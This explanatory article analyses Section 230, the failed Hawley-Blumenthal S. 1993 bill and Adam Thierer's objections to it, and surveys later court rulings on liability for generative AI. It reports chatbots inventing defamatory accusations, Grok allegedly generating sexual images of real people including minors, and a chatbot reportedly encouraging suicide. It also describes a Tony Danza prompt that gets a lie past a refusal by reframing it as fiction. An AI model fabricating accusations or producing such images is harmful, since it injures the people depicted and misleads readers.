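# Adam Thierer on Section 230 and liability for generative AI

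## What does Section 230 do, and what would the Hawley-Blumenthal bill have changed?

Section 230, a provision of US communications law enacted in 1996, prevents people in most cases from suing a website over words that somebody else posted there. It is unclear whether this protection covers generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that composes text, images or sound on request, because a chatbot's answer might count as the words of the company that runs it rather than somebody else's. In June 2023 US Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), which would have removed the protection from claims involving generative AI. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst in Washington, opposed the bill.

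Thierer has written about digital policy since 1991 and is a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, according to the R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer* page. He previously spent 12 years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. An earlier R Street Institute biography describes his outlook as "rooted in the idea of 'permissionless innovation'", which is also the title of his 2016 book. Under this principle, people should be free to release new technologies by default, and society should deal with problems as they arise. A liability shield supports this principle because lawsuits, like licensing requirements, can keep technologies off the market. A company that expects to pay for every misuse of its product may never release it. In *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, an essay for R Street in December 2023, Thierer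 and Shoshana Weissmann wrote that Section 230 has probably generated more economic growth than any other provision Congress has enacted in recent decades. They supported this with figures for the size of the digital economy, which do not isolate the statute's contribution.

### How the shield works

Section 230 appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, a title that describes only half of what it does. Its core is subsection (c)(1), a single 26-word sentence whose effect depends mostly on three phrases.

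Section 230 protects any "provider or user of an interactive computer service". An interactive computer service is any service that lets multiple users reach a computer server, a definition broad enough to include Facebook, Google and Amazon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The law bars treating the protected party as the "publisher or speaker" of information, but only if that information was "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service that helped make the material cannot claim that it came from another provider.

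Suppose a user of a social network falsely accuses a dentist of selling patients' painkillers. The dentist can sue the user, who wrote the post. A defamation suit against the network fails because it would treat the network as the publisher of the user's words. A second user who only reposts the accusation has the same protection, since Section 230 covers users as well as companies. But if the network's own staff write a headline repeating the accusation, the network is the content provider for that headline, and the dentist can sue over it.

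Real disputes are often less clear-cut, and many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com, a site for finding someone to share a home. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the site was immune for an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, even if some wrote discriminatory things. It was not immune for the search and email systems it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

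Section 230's immunity lets a judge dismiss a suit before discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery is expensive even for a defendant who did nothing wrong, and much of the immunity's value lies in avoiding it.

Subsection (c)(2)(A) separately protects decisions to take material down. A service or user is not liable for restricting material that it considers obscene, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", if it acts voluntarily and in good faith. If the network deletes the accusation against the dentist and the angry author sues, the network can invoke this clause. It is a weaker defence than (c)(1) because good faith is a question of fact, which a judge may not be able to settle without discovery.

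Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges, intellectual property claims or communications privacy law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex trafficking claims and charges. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but nobody can impose liability under a state law that is inconsistent with it. This protection matters so much because most defamation and negligence claims arise under state law.

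### The two clauses of S. 1993

Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill is barely a page long. Its first clause would have added another exception to Section 230's list. Except for (c)(2)(A), Section 230 would not have limited civil claims or criminal charges, under federal or state law, against an online service provider if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by that service. The second clause would have defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

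The 2023 bill's wording closely follows that of the 2018 sex trafficking exception, including the opening phrase and the preservation of (c)(2)(A). But the 2018 exception applies to conduct that violates particular trafficking and prostitution statutes, while the bill would have applied to any kind of claim, from defamation to negligence, if the conduct involved generative AI.

The bill did not specify how large a part generative AI had to play in the conduct for the exception to apply. If the network's own chatbot had invented the story about the dentist, the exception would clearly have applied. If a user had written the lie and then used the network's AI writing assistant to fix the grammar, the conduct would arguably still "involve" generative AI, even though the assistant added nothing defamatory. A post typed by hand on a network that merely offers such an assistant is harder to call.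 The network could argue that the tool was not part of the conduct behind the claim, but it would have had to make that argument in court. The bill's definition of generative AI adds to the uncertainty because it depends on what a system can produce, so a system that can write new text meets it even while doing something else, such as sorting posts.

The bill's wording limited the exception in two ways. The AI had to be used or provided "by the interactive computer service", so a social network would have kept its immunity for a lie that a user composed with another company's chatbot and pasted into a post. The exception also applied only to providers, so users who passed on AI-generated material would have kept whatever protection they had.

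The bill would have removed a defence without creating a new right to sue. An injured person would still have needed an existing legal claim and the evidence to prove it. The sponsors presented it differently. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, announced that the bill would "empower Americans harmed by generative AI models" to take the companies to court, and Axios' *First look* report wrongly described this as a separate provision. The press release is defensible only in the loose sense that the bill would have let plaintiffs proceed where Section 230 would otherwise have blocked their suits. If Section 230 never applied to a claim, the plaintiff would have gained only certainty that it didn't.

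The same release is inconsistent about whether AI companies already had immunity. It describes the bill as a measure to "clarify" that the immunity does not apply to generative AI, and a few paragraphs later as one that "strips immunity from AI companies". Only the second description implies that the companies had immunity. Courts had not ruled on the question in 2023.

### The sponsors' reasons

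The sponsors' first example was deepfakes, realistic false images of real people. Their release warned that ordinary people could suffer "life-destroying consequences" for things they never said or did, and argued that complicit companies should answer for it in court. Blumenthal argued that AI companies should have to take responsibility for the decisions they make while developing products, as ordinary businesses do. Hawley spoke mostly of regret over social media. "We can't make the same mistakes with generative AI," he said, meaning that Congress had protected a young industry and then found the protection very hard to remove.

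Hawley developed the case in a Senate floor speech that December, printed in the Congressional Record (2023) under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024*, the defence bill then before the chamber. He described a chatbot that had asked a user who later killed himself why he had not done it sooner. He compared AI companies with Johnson & Johnson, which he said stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because people sued. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, he said, "doesn't contain regulation"; it would let parents sue on the same terms as anyone else, and "they may win; they may not". This described the bill's text more accurately than his office's press release had.

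He also pointed out that he had asked AI companies testifying before the Judiciary Committee whether Section 230 covered them, and all of them had said no. If they meant it, he argued, a bill confirming their answer should have had little effect on them. But the bill's wording went well beyond a chatbot's own output, to any conduct that "involves" generative AI.

Other parts of the speech conflict with the statute. Hawley called the technology companies "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do", but Section 230 has exceptions and does not protect a service from liability for content it helps to create. He also told the Senate that a parent could do nothing in court about a chatbot that had recommended suicide to a child, though no court had held that. Two weeks later, the Congressional Research Service described two ongoing defamation suits over AI outputs, and neither defendant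 had raised Section 230.

Regret over social media has continued since the bill died. In a February 2026 letter opposing a broad federal override of state AI laws, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argued that giving AI companies a similar immunity would repeat the mistake "at a far larger scale".

### From the May 2023 hearing to the Senate floor

The bill grew out of close cooperation between its sponsors. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. On May 16, 2023, they held a hearing at which all three witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that Congress needed to act on AI. Thierer published a response the same day. He lists it among his writings as *Here Come the Code Cops*, and in the subtitle he warns of an "FDA for Algorithms", a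 reference to the US agency that approves drugs. The senators introduced the bill, S. 1993, on June 14.

In early September the two senators followed the bill with a much broader plan. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) quotes Blumenthal calling it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts as licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. The accountability part included the Section 230 change. The law firm Akin noted in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) that it also included a private right of action, which S. 1993 lacked. That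 right would let injured people sue under the new law itself.

Thierer attacked the framework within days, and in December he and Weissmann presented S. 1993 as one part of it, alongside the licences and the new agency. This is politically fair, since Blumenthal himself had called the bill "the first step in our effort to write the rules of AI". But the bill came three months before the framework, and Congress could have passed it alone. It would have created no agency and required no licence, so objections to licensing do not count against it.

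By then Hawley was preparing to pass the bill without a debate. On December 11 a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders opposing it, warning of harm to free expression, content moderation and innovation. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, organised the letter, according to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The ten organisations that signed were an unusual mix that included the American Civil Liberties Union, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute (2023). Thierer did not sign personally, but a footnote in the letter cites his essay with Weissmann.

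Two days later Hawley asked for unanimous consent, a procedure by which the Senate passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* expressed surprise and pointed to Cruz's own long record of attacks on Section 230. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which had jurisdiction, and he complained first that the committee had neither held a hearing on the bill nor marked it up. He also argued that the United States was ahead of China in AI investment, by more than 14 to 1 that year, and that letting trial lawyers sue every technology company over AI would put that lead at risk.

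Thierer and Weissmann had made a similar argument about China a week earlier, but Cruz did not share their view of Section 230. He told Hawley that the law was "too broad" and that he was open to using liability against large technology companies if Congress targeted particular conduct. He wanted companies to lose their immunity when they censored speech.

### What followed

The objection ended the bill's progress. BillTrack50's *US S1993* entry lists it as dead on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended, and neither sponsor appears to have reintroduced it under the same name or in the same form. Its central idea has returned in other bills. The Deepfake Liability Act, a House bill from December 2025, would exclude AI-generated content from Section 230 immunity, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act* summary. A witness before the Senate Commerce Committee has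 since urged Congress to pass a bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, which the witness said would make clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal now sponsor a more drastic bill, the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which Lindsey Graham of South Carolina introduced on December 17, 2025. It would repeal Section 230 outright, for both social networks and AI companies, two years after enactment. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 contains the same two-year repeal, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

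Hawley told the Senate that S. 1993 contained no direct regulation, but he has since proposed some. His GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

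## Does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

S. 1993 would have removed Section 230 protection from AI companies, which matters only to the extent that they have it. Whether they do depends on whose words make up a chatbot's answer. Thierer and Weissmann addressed this question in one short paragraph of their December 2023 essay for the R Street Institute. They wrote that courts have regularly applied Section 230 to the output of algorithms, including the text snippets in Google's search results, because the snippets derive from third-party information. They added that ChatGPT's answers draw on third-party content in a similar way and so "may well be covered".

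Thierer and Weissmann made this claim cautiously, writing of "a very real case" for coverage and conceding that scholars disagree. They were less cautious at the top of the essay, where they described the bill as "the repeal of Section 230 protections for generative AI". Congress can only repeal a protection that exists, and they later argued only that this one might.

### How far the snippet analogy goes

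The main authority for the analogy is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a 2016 federal appeals court decision. A man searched Google for his own name and found a snippet that wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. He sued Google for defamation and lost. The Congressional Research Service explains that Google had performed "some automated editorial acts" on other people's text, such as removing spaces and changing the font, but that these acts did not materially contribute to the alleged defamation. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023), the court accepted that one could regard the snippet as a separate creation, but it derived entirely from what third parties had written.

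The case helps Thierer and Weissmann in one respect they don't mention, because Google kept its immunity even though the search page gave a false impression. But Google's software hadn't written anything itself. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and it may produce a sentence that nobody has written before. Henderson and colleagues report that an earlier version of ChatGPT falsely said their co-author Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suspect that the model linked him to the subject because he had written academic articles about it. So the answer drew on third-party information, but the accusation wasn't in that information. The snippet, the invented verdict and most newspaper articles are all "derived from third-party information", so that description can't decide whether Section 230 applies.

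Autocomplete may be a better comparison than snippets. Two federal trial courts have held that Section 230 protects search engines from liability for suggesting allegedly defamatory search terms. The courts reasoned that a suggestion shows only that other users and websites have connected the plaintiff's name with those words. A language model also predicts words from patterns in other people's text. But a suggested search term asserts very little, whereas a chatbot can state in a full sentence that somebody committed a crime.

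### Three outputs under the material contribution test

Under the "material contribution" test, which the court used to divide the Roommates.com site into protected and unprotected parts, a service doesn't lose immunity just by handling or editing content. But it can lose immunity for content it didn't write. In *FTC v. Accusearch*, an appeals court denied immunity to a website that sold information from confidential telephone records. Outside researchers had obtained the records, but the website had paid them to do it, and the illegal act was disclosing the records.

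Suppose a blogger falsely writes that a dentist sells patients' painkillers, and somebody asks a chatbot about the dentist. If the chatbot quotes the blog word for word and names it, Section 230 very probably protects the company, because everything defamatory in the answer came from the blogger. But a quotation can still mislead. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with text from a medical website's list of things *not* to do. All the words came from the website, but the system reversed their meaning by leaving out the heading, and a court might well treat that as a material contribution.

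A summary is a harder case. If the chatbot writes that a blogger accuses the dentist of selling painkillers, it is repeating an existing accusation in a new sentence, and the company has a decent argument that it contributed nothing unlawful. But the statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone who develops information even "in part", and composing a summary looks a lot like developing information. The company's position gets worse if the chatbot states that the dentist sells painkillers without mentioning the blogger.

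A summary can also combine accurate facts into a false statement. In one of the 2023 defamation suits, a man alleged that an AI summary on Microsoft's Bing had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact could have come from a good source, but the defamatory part was the combination, which Bing's software had produced.

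If there is no blog and the chatbot invents the accusation, the only third party the company can name as the author is the person who typed the question. Someone who only asks who the dentist is has not written an accusation. Thierer and Weissmann chose an example more favourable to the company, in which a user asks ChatGPT for a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. They objected that the bill would make OpenAI liable for content "the user forced it to assemble". The user supplies the malice in their example, but the model invents the claim that Danza hates puppies. Because the statute allows for more than one content provider, the user's responsibility doesn't clear the company.

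### The case against coverage

Former Representative Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not protect AI companies in this way. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes Cox's reasoning that a service is protected only if it did not contribute to creating or developing the content, and ChatGPT creates content. The two men's opinion is good evidence of what they intended, but it doesn't bind courts, which have to interpret the words Congress passed.

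People often cite Justice Neil Gorsuch for the same view because of a remark he made in February 2023, during the Supreme Court's hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. Gorsuch said that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", which goes beyond picking or digesting existing content, "and that is not protected". He was setting up a question to a lawyer, and he added "let's assume that's right" before asking what followed for YouTube. The Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

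Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, published the fullest early argument against coverage that same week, in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (Perault, 2023). He argued that coverage depends on whether a model "develops" content at least in part. He found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model had not done so when it had drafted a text or summarised search results. Twitter, by comparison, does not draft its users' tweets. He thought Section 230 might still apply where a model only ranks search results or picks out a passage to highlight.

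Perault shared Thierer's worry that liability would hold the technology back. Because he thought the existing law offered no protection, he asked Congress for a new one. His preferred version would have given language models a narrow immunity for two years while researchers collected data on the models' output and the harm it caused.

John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, agreed with Perault about the law and opposed the new immunity. In Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney*, he argued that a model transforms its training material so thoroughly that its output is new information. At most, he wrote, the company, the user and the people who wrote the training texts are co-creators, and a co-creator has no protection. He compared the company to a person who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then makes a video repeating the claims. That person is liable for the new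 video and can't blame YouTube. This is the most direct answer to Thierer and Weissmann, because Bergmayer accepts that the information came from elsewhere but denies that this protects the company. His argument might even remove protection from the fair summary of the dentist's blog, although he doesn't require protected content to be verbatim.

### Miers's change of view, and the argument from design

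Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, made the snippet comparison in March 2023, nine months before Thierer and Weissmann. She argued that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input" and produces nothing until a user prompts it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, a Techdirt article republished by Above the Law, endorsed her argument. It asked at what point a service becomes an author, since Google's search engine also takes a user's query, consults a huge store of other people's text and returns a summary. That question is a good one for the middle cases, but it is much less useful for an accusation that appears in no source.

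Miers has since changed her position. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing" rather than merely remixing third-party content, which makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" and leaves them unprotected by Section 230. She now expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity, suited to its mixed authorship, and she finds it hard to justify liability where a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. An immunity on those terms would cover many Tony Danza cases, but it would require a new law.

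The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* summarises an article by the lawyer Louis Shaheen, who concludes that the statute's language does protect AI companies because their output stems from what users type. Shaheen considers this result harmful and would limit the protection to companies that take preventive measures.

Henderson and colleagues argue that whether Section 230 covers generative AI depends on the system. They place systems on a spectrum from a search engine that retrieves text, which the law is more likely to cover, to a "creative engine", which it is less likely to cover. A system that can only quote is near the search engine end. One that looks up documents and paraphrases them is somewhere in the middle, because it can add claims that none of the documents contain. A basic model that generates text freely is the least likely to be covered.

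How a company trains its model also affects its claim to immunity. Companies often hire people to write example answers or correct bad ones, which makes a system safer but also makes the company look more like the author of what the system produces. A company that relied on ratings from its ordinary users instead would have a better claim to immunity but would be more exposed to users who set out to corrupt the model. Courts that took this distinction seriously would therefore reward the less safe method.

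If coverage varies this much with design, Thierer and Weissmann have a better objection to S. 1993 than their snippet analogy. The bill would have removed immunity from systems that only quote as well as from those that invent content. Brown makes this argument, and it holds even if Section 230 doesn't protect most chatbot output.

### Does Thierer think the protection already exists?

Thierer's later remarks don't settle this. In spring 2024 he told a reporter that if you ask lawmakers what to do about Section 230, many will answer "We should gut it", so companies were eager to keep the existing law and not agitate for changes. R Street's *The AI Industry Is Steaming Toward A Legal Iceberg* excerpts his comments. This explains why AI companies did not ask for the kind of law Perault wanted. A company could lose its secure protection for users' posts while trying to confirm a doubtful one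 for its chatbot.

That May, another press report described Thierer as worried about what would happen if Congress didn't "extend" Section 230 to cover AI tools, according to R Street's *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*. The word "extend", which implies that the tools are not covered yet, is the reporter's. Thierer's quoted phrase was "the ambiguity about liability", which fits with what he and Weissmann had written five months earlier. The most likely reading is that he thinks current law arguably covers AI output, that only Congress could make this certain, and that he doesn't trust Congress to try. He has not claimed that AI companies already have the immunity.

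### US rulings up to late 2026

As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content (Fortune, 2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel noted in April 2026 that courts had been handling the early cases under ordinary legal principles without discussing Section 230.

The closest thing to an answer is a March 24, 2026 ruling in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertisements rather than chatbots. Investors who lost money after clicking on Facebook and Instagram ads for a penny stock scam alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images for advertisers. Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that if a scammer asks for an ad promising enormous weekly returns and the tool writes new sales talk, the scammer has provided the inspiration,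 "but that language is still the creation of Meta". *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading the decision to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes, as opposed to material it repeats verbatim.

Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta* the same day. In that nearly identical suit, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scam ads, and Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers had created the fraudulent content themselves. Together, the two rulings put the boundary of Section 230's protection between distributing content and composing it, as Perault had. They also count against the Danza example, because the user in *Bouck* had also supplied the dishonest idea.

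But *Bouck* is a weak precedent. The judge assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the decision does not bind other courts, as the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out. In June, Seeborg dismissed the case. The investors had overcome Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped write the false statements, but he held that this allegation made the case a securities fraud suit, which federal law does not allow plaintiffs to bring under state law. The dismissal makes an appeals court less likely to review the Section 230 ruling.

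In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring still described the status of generative AI outputs as "an issue of first impression", meaning courts have no settled precedent to follow. The firm's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) also covers decisions on related questions. In 2024 the Northern California court held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. That same year, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's algorithm when it recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. Thierer and Weissmann had relied on courts regularly protecting what algorithms produce, and *Anderson* made that premise less secure.

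Appellate guidance may take a while. In August 2026 Judge Nguyen (2026), writing for a federal appeals panel in San Francisco in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a trial judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 immunity. Meanwhile, defamation claims are moving ahead. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google proceed, over false sexual assault accusations that its Bard chatbot had allegedly spread. A successful Section 230 defence would have ended that suit.

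### Grok's images

Lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, could produce a clearer ruling. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised fake images of her. Her complaint, The Verge reported, calls Grok's output "xAI's own creation" to pre-empt a Section 230 defence. Three Tennessee teenagers filed a similar suit in California in March, alleging that Grok had turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified the teenagers' suit as a possible test of Section 230.

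These plaintiffs have a strong position under the material contribution test. A user may upload the photo and ask for the nudity, but the software makes the unlawful part of the image. xAI's best reply would be that Grok only carried out the user's instruction, but Meta lost a similar argument in March.

So far the parties have fought largely over where to hold the trials. X's terms direct users to sue in northern Texas, and in July a federal judge in New York refused to pause the transfer of one such suit to Texas, according to Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI has also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, and in September a federal court declined to suspend the ban while the case continues. The reasons quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt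 to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) are the public interest in the law and xAI's delay in challenging it, so the decision offers little guidance on Section 230.

### The Munich ruling

A German court has rejected the snippet analogy. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. One claim was that a publisher ran subscription scams. The Decoder (2026) reports that the court distinguished AI Overviews, which compose new content loosely based on sources, from ordinary search results, which list and quote sources. The court therefore held Google directly liable and did not apply the German case law that shields search engines.

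According to PPC Land, the written judgment rests on three grounds: Google's software composes the wording of the overviews, some of their claims appear in none of the sources, and a person harmed by such a falsehood would have no legal remedy if the overviews counted as ordinary search results. The court was applying German law, so its ruling has no authority over the meaning of Section 230, and Google has said it will appeal. But the first two grounds match the American arguments about who creates content, and the third resembles the law professor Eugene Volokh's objection that immunity for an AI's libel would leave the victim with nobody to sue. The person who wrote a post is still liable when Section 230 protects the social network, but there is no such person when a chatbot invents an accusation in answer to an innocent question.

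## How much would the bill have harmed AI developers?

Thierer and Weissmann spent most of their R Street Institute essay on what would happen if AI companies had no immunity. They argued that people will always try to misuse AI tools and will find ways around companies' rules. Without immunity, companies would be liable for the results, so "AI companies could not operate at all". In their view, the United States would then lose ground to China and other countries trying to catch up.

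Users will almost certainly get around the rules, but it doesn't follow that companies would have to answer for whatever users extract. Even without immunity, a company would have to pay for what its product writes only if somebody sued it and proved a claim. Whether companies would shut down therefore depends on how many claims would succeed and how much it would cost to defeat the rest.

Thierer later put more weight on small developers. In May 2024 he said "the ambiguity about liability" was especially bad for small AI firms and for open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. They "could be decimated as frivolous legal claims accumulate". The remark appeared in The Washington Post, according to Slashdot's *Are AI-Generated Search Results Still Protected by Section 230?*, though R Street's repost doesn't name the outlet. This complaint differs from his complaint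 about the bill. S. 1993 would have ended the ambiguity over immunity, though not in the way Thierer wanted, and its defeat left the ambiguity in place.

### The Tony Danza example

The essay's main illustration uses two prompts about Tony Danza. In the first, a user types "Create a harmful lie about Tony Danza", and ChatGPT refuses. Thierer and Weissmann ask the reader to imagine that it had replied that Danza is known for hating puppies. In the second, the user tells ChatGPT to assume that Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason. ChatGPT invents a rare allergy to puppies that might not extend to adult dogs, and adds that the story is "entirely a work of fiction". Somebody could then copy only the sentence about the allergy, without the disclaimers, and circulate it as fact. Thierer and Weissmann wrote that OpenAI would face liability under the bill.

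To win a defamation suit in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm resulted, though the law presumes harm for some accusations. Danza would struggle to show that the allergy story was a statement of fact, because the reply includes disclaimers that it is fiction and its only reader is the user who asked for fiction. An allergy is also unlikely to hurt Danza's reputation. The version without the disclaimers could mislead people, but the user made and published that version, so the user is the obvious person for Danza to sue.

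Fault would be even harder to prove. Danza is a public figure, so he would have to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody at OpenAI would normally know that a particular reply existed. Danza would have a better case over the unlabelled lie about hating puppies, particularly if he had complained and the company had let its chatbot keep repeating it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, the law professor Eugene Volokh counts claims over fake quotations that continue after a warning among the strongest against AI companies.

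One case went much as this analysis would predict. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 after ChatGPT gave a journalist named Riehl a summary of a lawsuit that falsely described Walters as an accused embezzler. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, lists three independent grounds: the output had no defamatory meaning, Walters had not shown fault, and he had not shown damages. Under Georgia law, the question is whether a reader could have "reasonably understood" the statement as describing actual facts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT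 sometimes made things up. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false. On actual malice, OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn say that Walters had no evidence that the company knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the risk of a false answer to this user.

Walters had a stronger claim than Danza would have, because the false summary concerned a crime and nobody had asked the chatbot to make something up. OpenAI still won on three grounds, none of which was Section 230. But this was one trial court's ruling, and Riehl was an unusually sceptical reader. A plaintiff whose employer or bank believed the chatbot might have a better chance of winning. Volokh has argued that a statement can be defamatory even if its readers realise there is a considerable risk that it is wrong.

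### The cost of winning

Thierer and Weissmann can reply that OpenAI needed about two years and a large law firm to win. A small company might go bankrupt before winning, or settle with someone who had no real claim. This argument is much better than the Danza example, and it holds even if every plaintiff would lose in court.

Volokh argues that once courts allow some claims over AI output, many more will follow, and companies will have to defend each one "at great expense" even when they win. He adds that juries will sometimes get the technical questions wrong. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk, in which case the richest companies could insure themselves but their upstart competitors could not. When he wrote, OpenAI appeared to have more than $10 billion in funding, enough to hire the best lawyers and pay the occasional verdict. Volokh also expects that companies may limit what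 their models output about real people, which would deprive users of accurate information as well as false information.

But Volokh doesn't think this settles the matter. Makers of other products have raised the same objection for decades, especially against suits over defective designs, and the law has generally allowed those suits anyway. The theory is that innovation shouldn't come at the expense of the people it injures, and that the threat of liability pushes companies to design safer products. Congress has not tried to encourage innovation by immunising makers of driverless cars. One could answer that a car crash is worse than a damaged reputation, and that the law should therefore protect AI companies only against claims that they negligently harmed somebody's reputation. Volokh considers this "a hard call".

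The bill's share of this cost depends on how often judges would have accepted a Section 230 defence. Suppose a small firm spends $500,000 defending a suit after an early motion to dismiss has failed. If judges would accept the defence nine times in ten, it saves the firm $450,000 per suit on average, and losing it could be ruinous. If they would accept it one time in ten, it saves $50,000, and the firm faces most of its legal costs with or without the bill. The *Bouck* ruling against Meta suggests the lower figure is closer for text a model invents. Developers of chatbots that only quote their sources would have had more to lose.

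The effect on open-source developers is even less clear. Thierer is right that they are vulnerable, because a volunteer who has published a model can't easily recall it and may have no income from it to pay a lawyer. But Section 230 protects services that give multiple users access to a server, and somebody who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop may not be using such a service. The developer might then have no Section 230 protection for the bill to remove. A developer who also hosts the model on a website would be in the same position as any other chatbot company.

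Startups that build on other companies' models also have reason to worry. Cistulli, in *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, argues that broad exclusions from the statute would burden smaller companies most and could leave the market to established ones. She proposes obligations that rise with a system's risk and a company's capacity, rather than continued immunity for everyone, and would let startups experiment under supervision.

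John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge accepts that large companies can better bear the cost of litigation and that liability shields can promote competition, but he denies that this justifies a shield for generative AI. He argues that a shield leaves other people to bear the harm from a "barely tested technology" while the companies take the profits. A national restaurant chain can also defend a food poisoning suit more easily than a family restaurant can, but he says this is no reason to make it "easier for small businesses to poison people".

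That works well against a firm whose product has injured somebody. It works less well against a firm that has injured nobody and still has to pay a lawyer, which is the case that worries Thierer. Bergmayer allows for this to some extent, since he would reconsider liability if the benefits of language models became apparent and frivolous lawsuits seemed to be holding them back. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT "mostly" seemed "like a fun toy". The benefits are much easier to see now, but nobody has shown that frivolous lawsuits are holding them back.

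### The danger to users' posts

The best objection to the bill is that it covers any conduct that "involves" generative AI, not just chatbots. Thierer and Weissmann quoted this wording but moved on without examining it. *S. 1993, "No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act"* (2023), by TechFreedom and co-signers including R Street, explained what it could mean for ordinary websites.

In the letter's example, a musician writes libellous lyrics and uses a platform's AI tool to produce the song, including synthetic vocals. The musician wrote every defamatory word, but the tool's provider could lose its immunity because the conduct involved generative AI. A social network can't reliably tell which posts its own AI helped to write, because users can save text from its writing assistant and post it weeks later. It would have to remove its AI tools or risk liability for every post. The signers considered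 accepting that risk "effectively" the same as repealing Section 230 in full.

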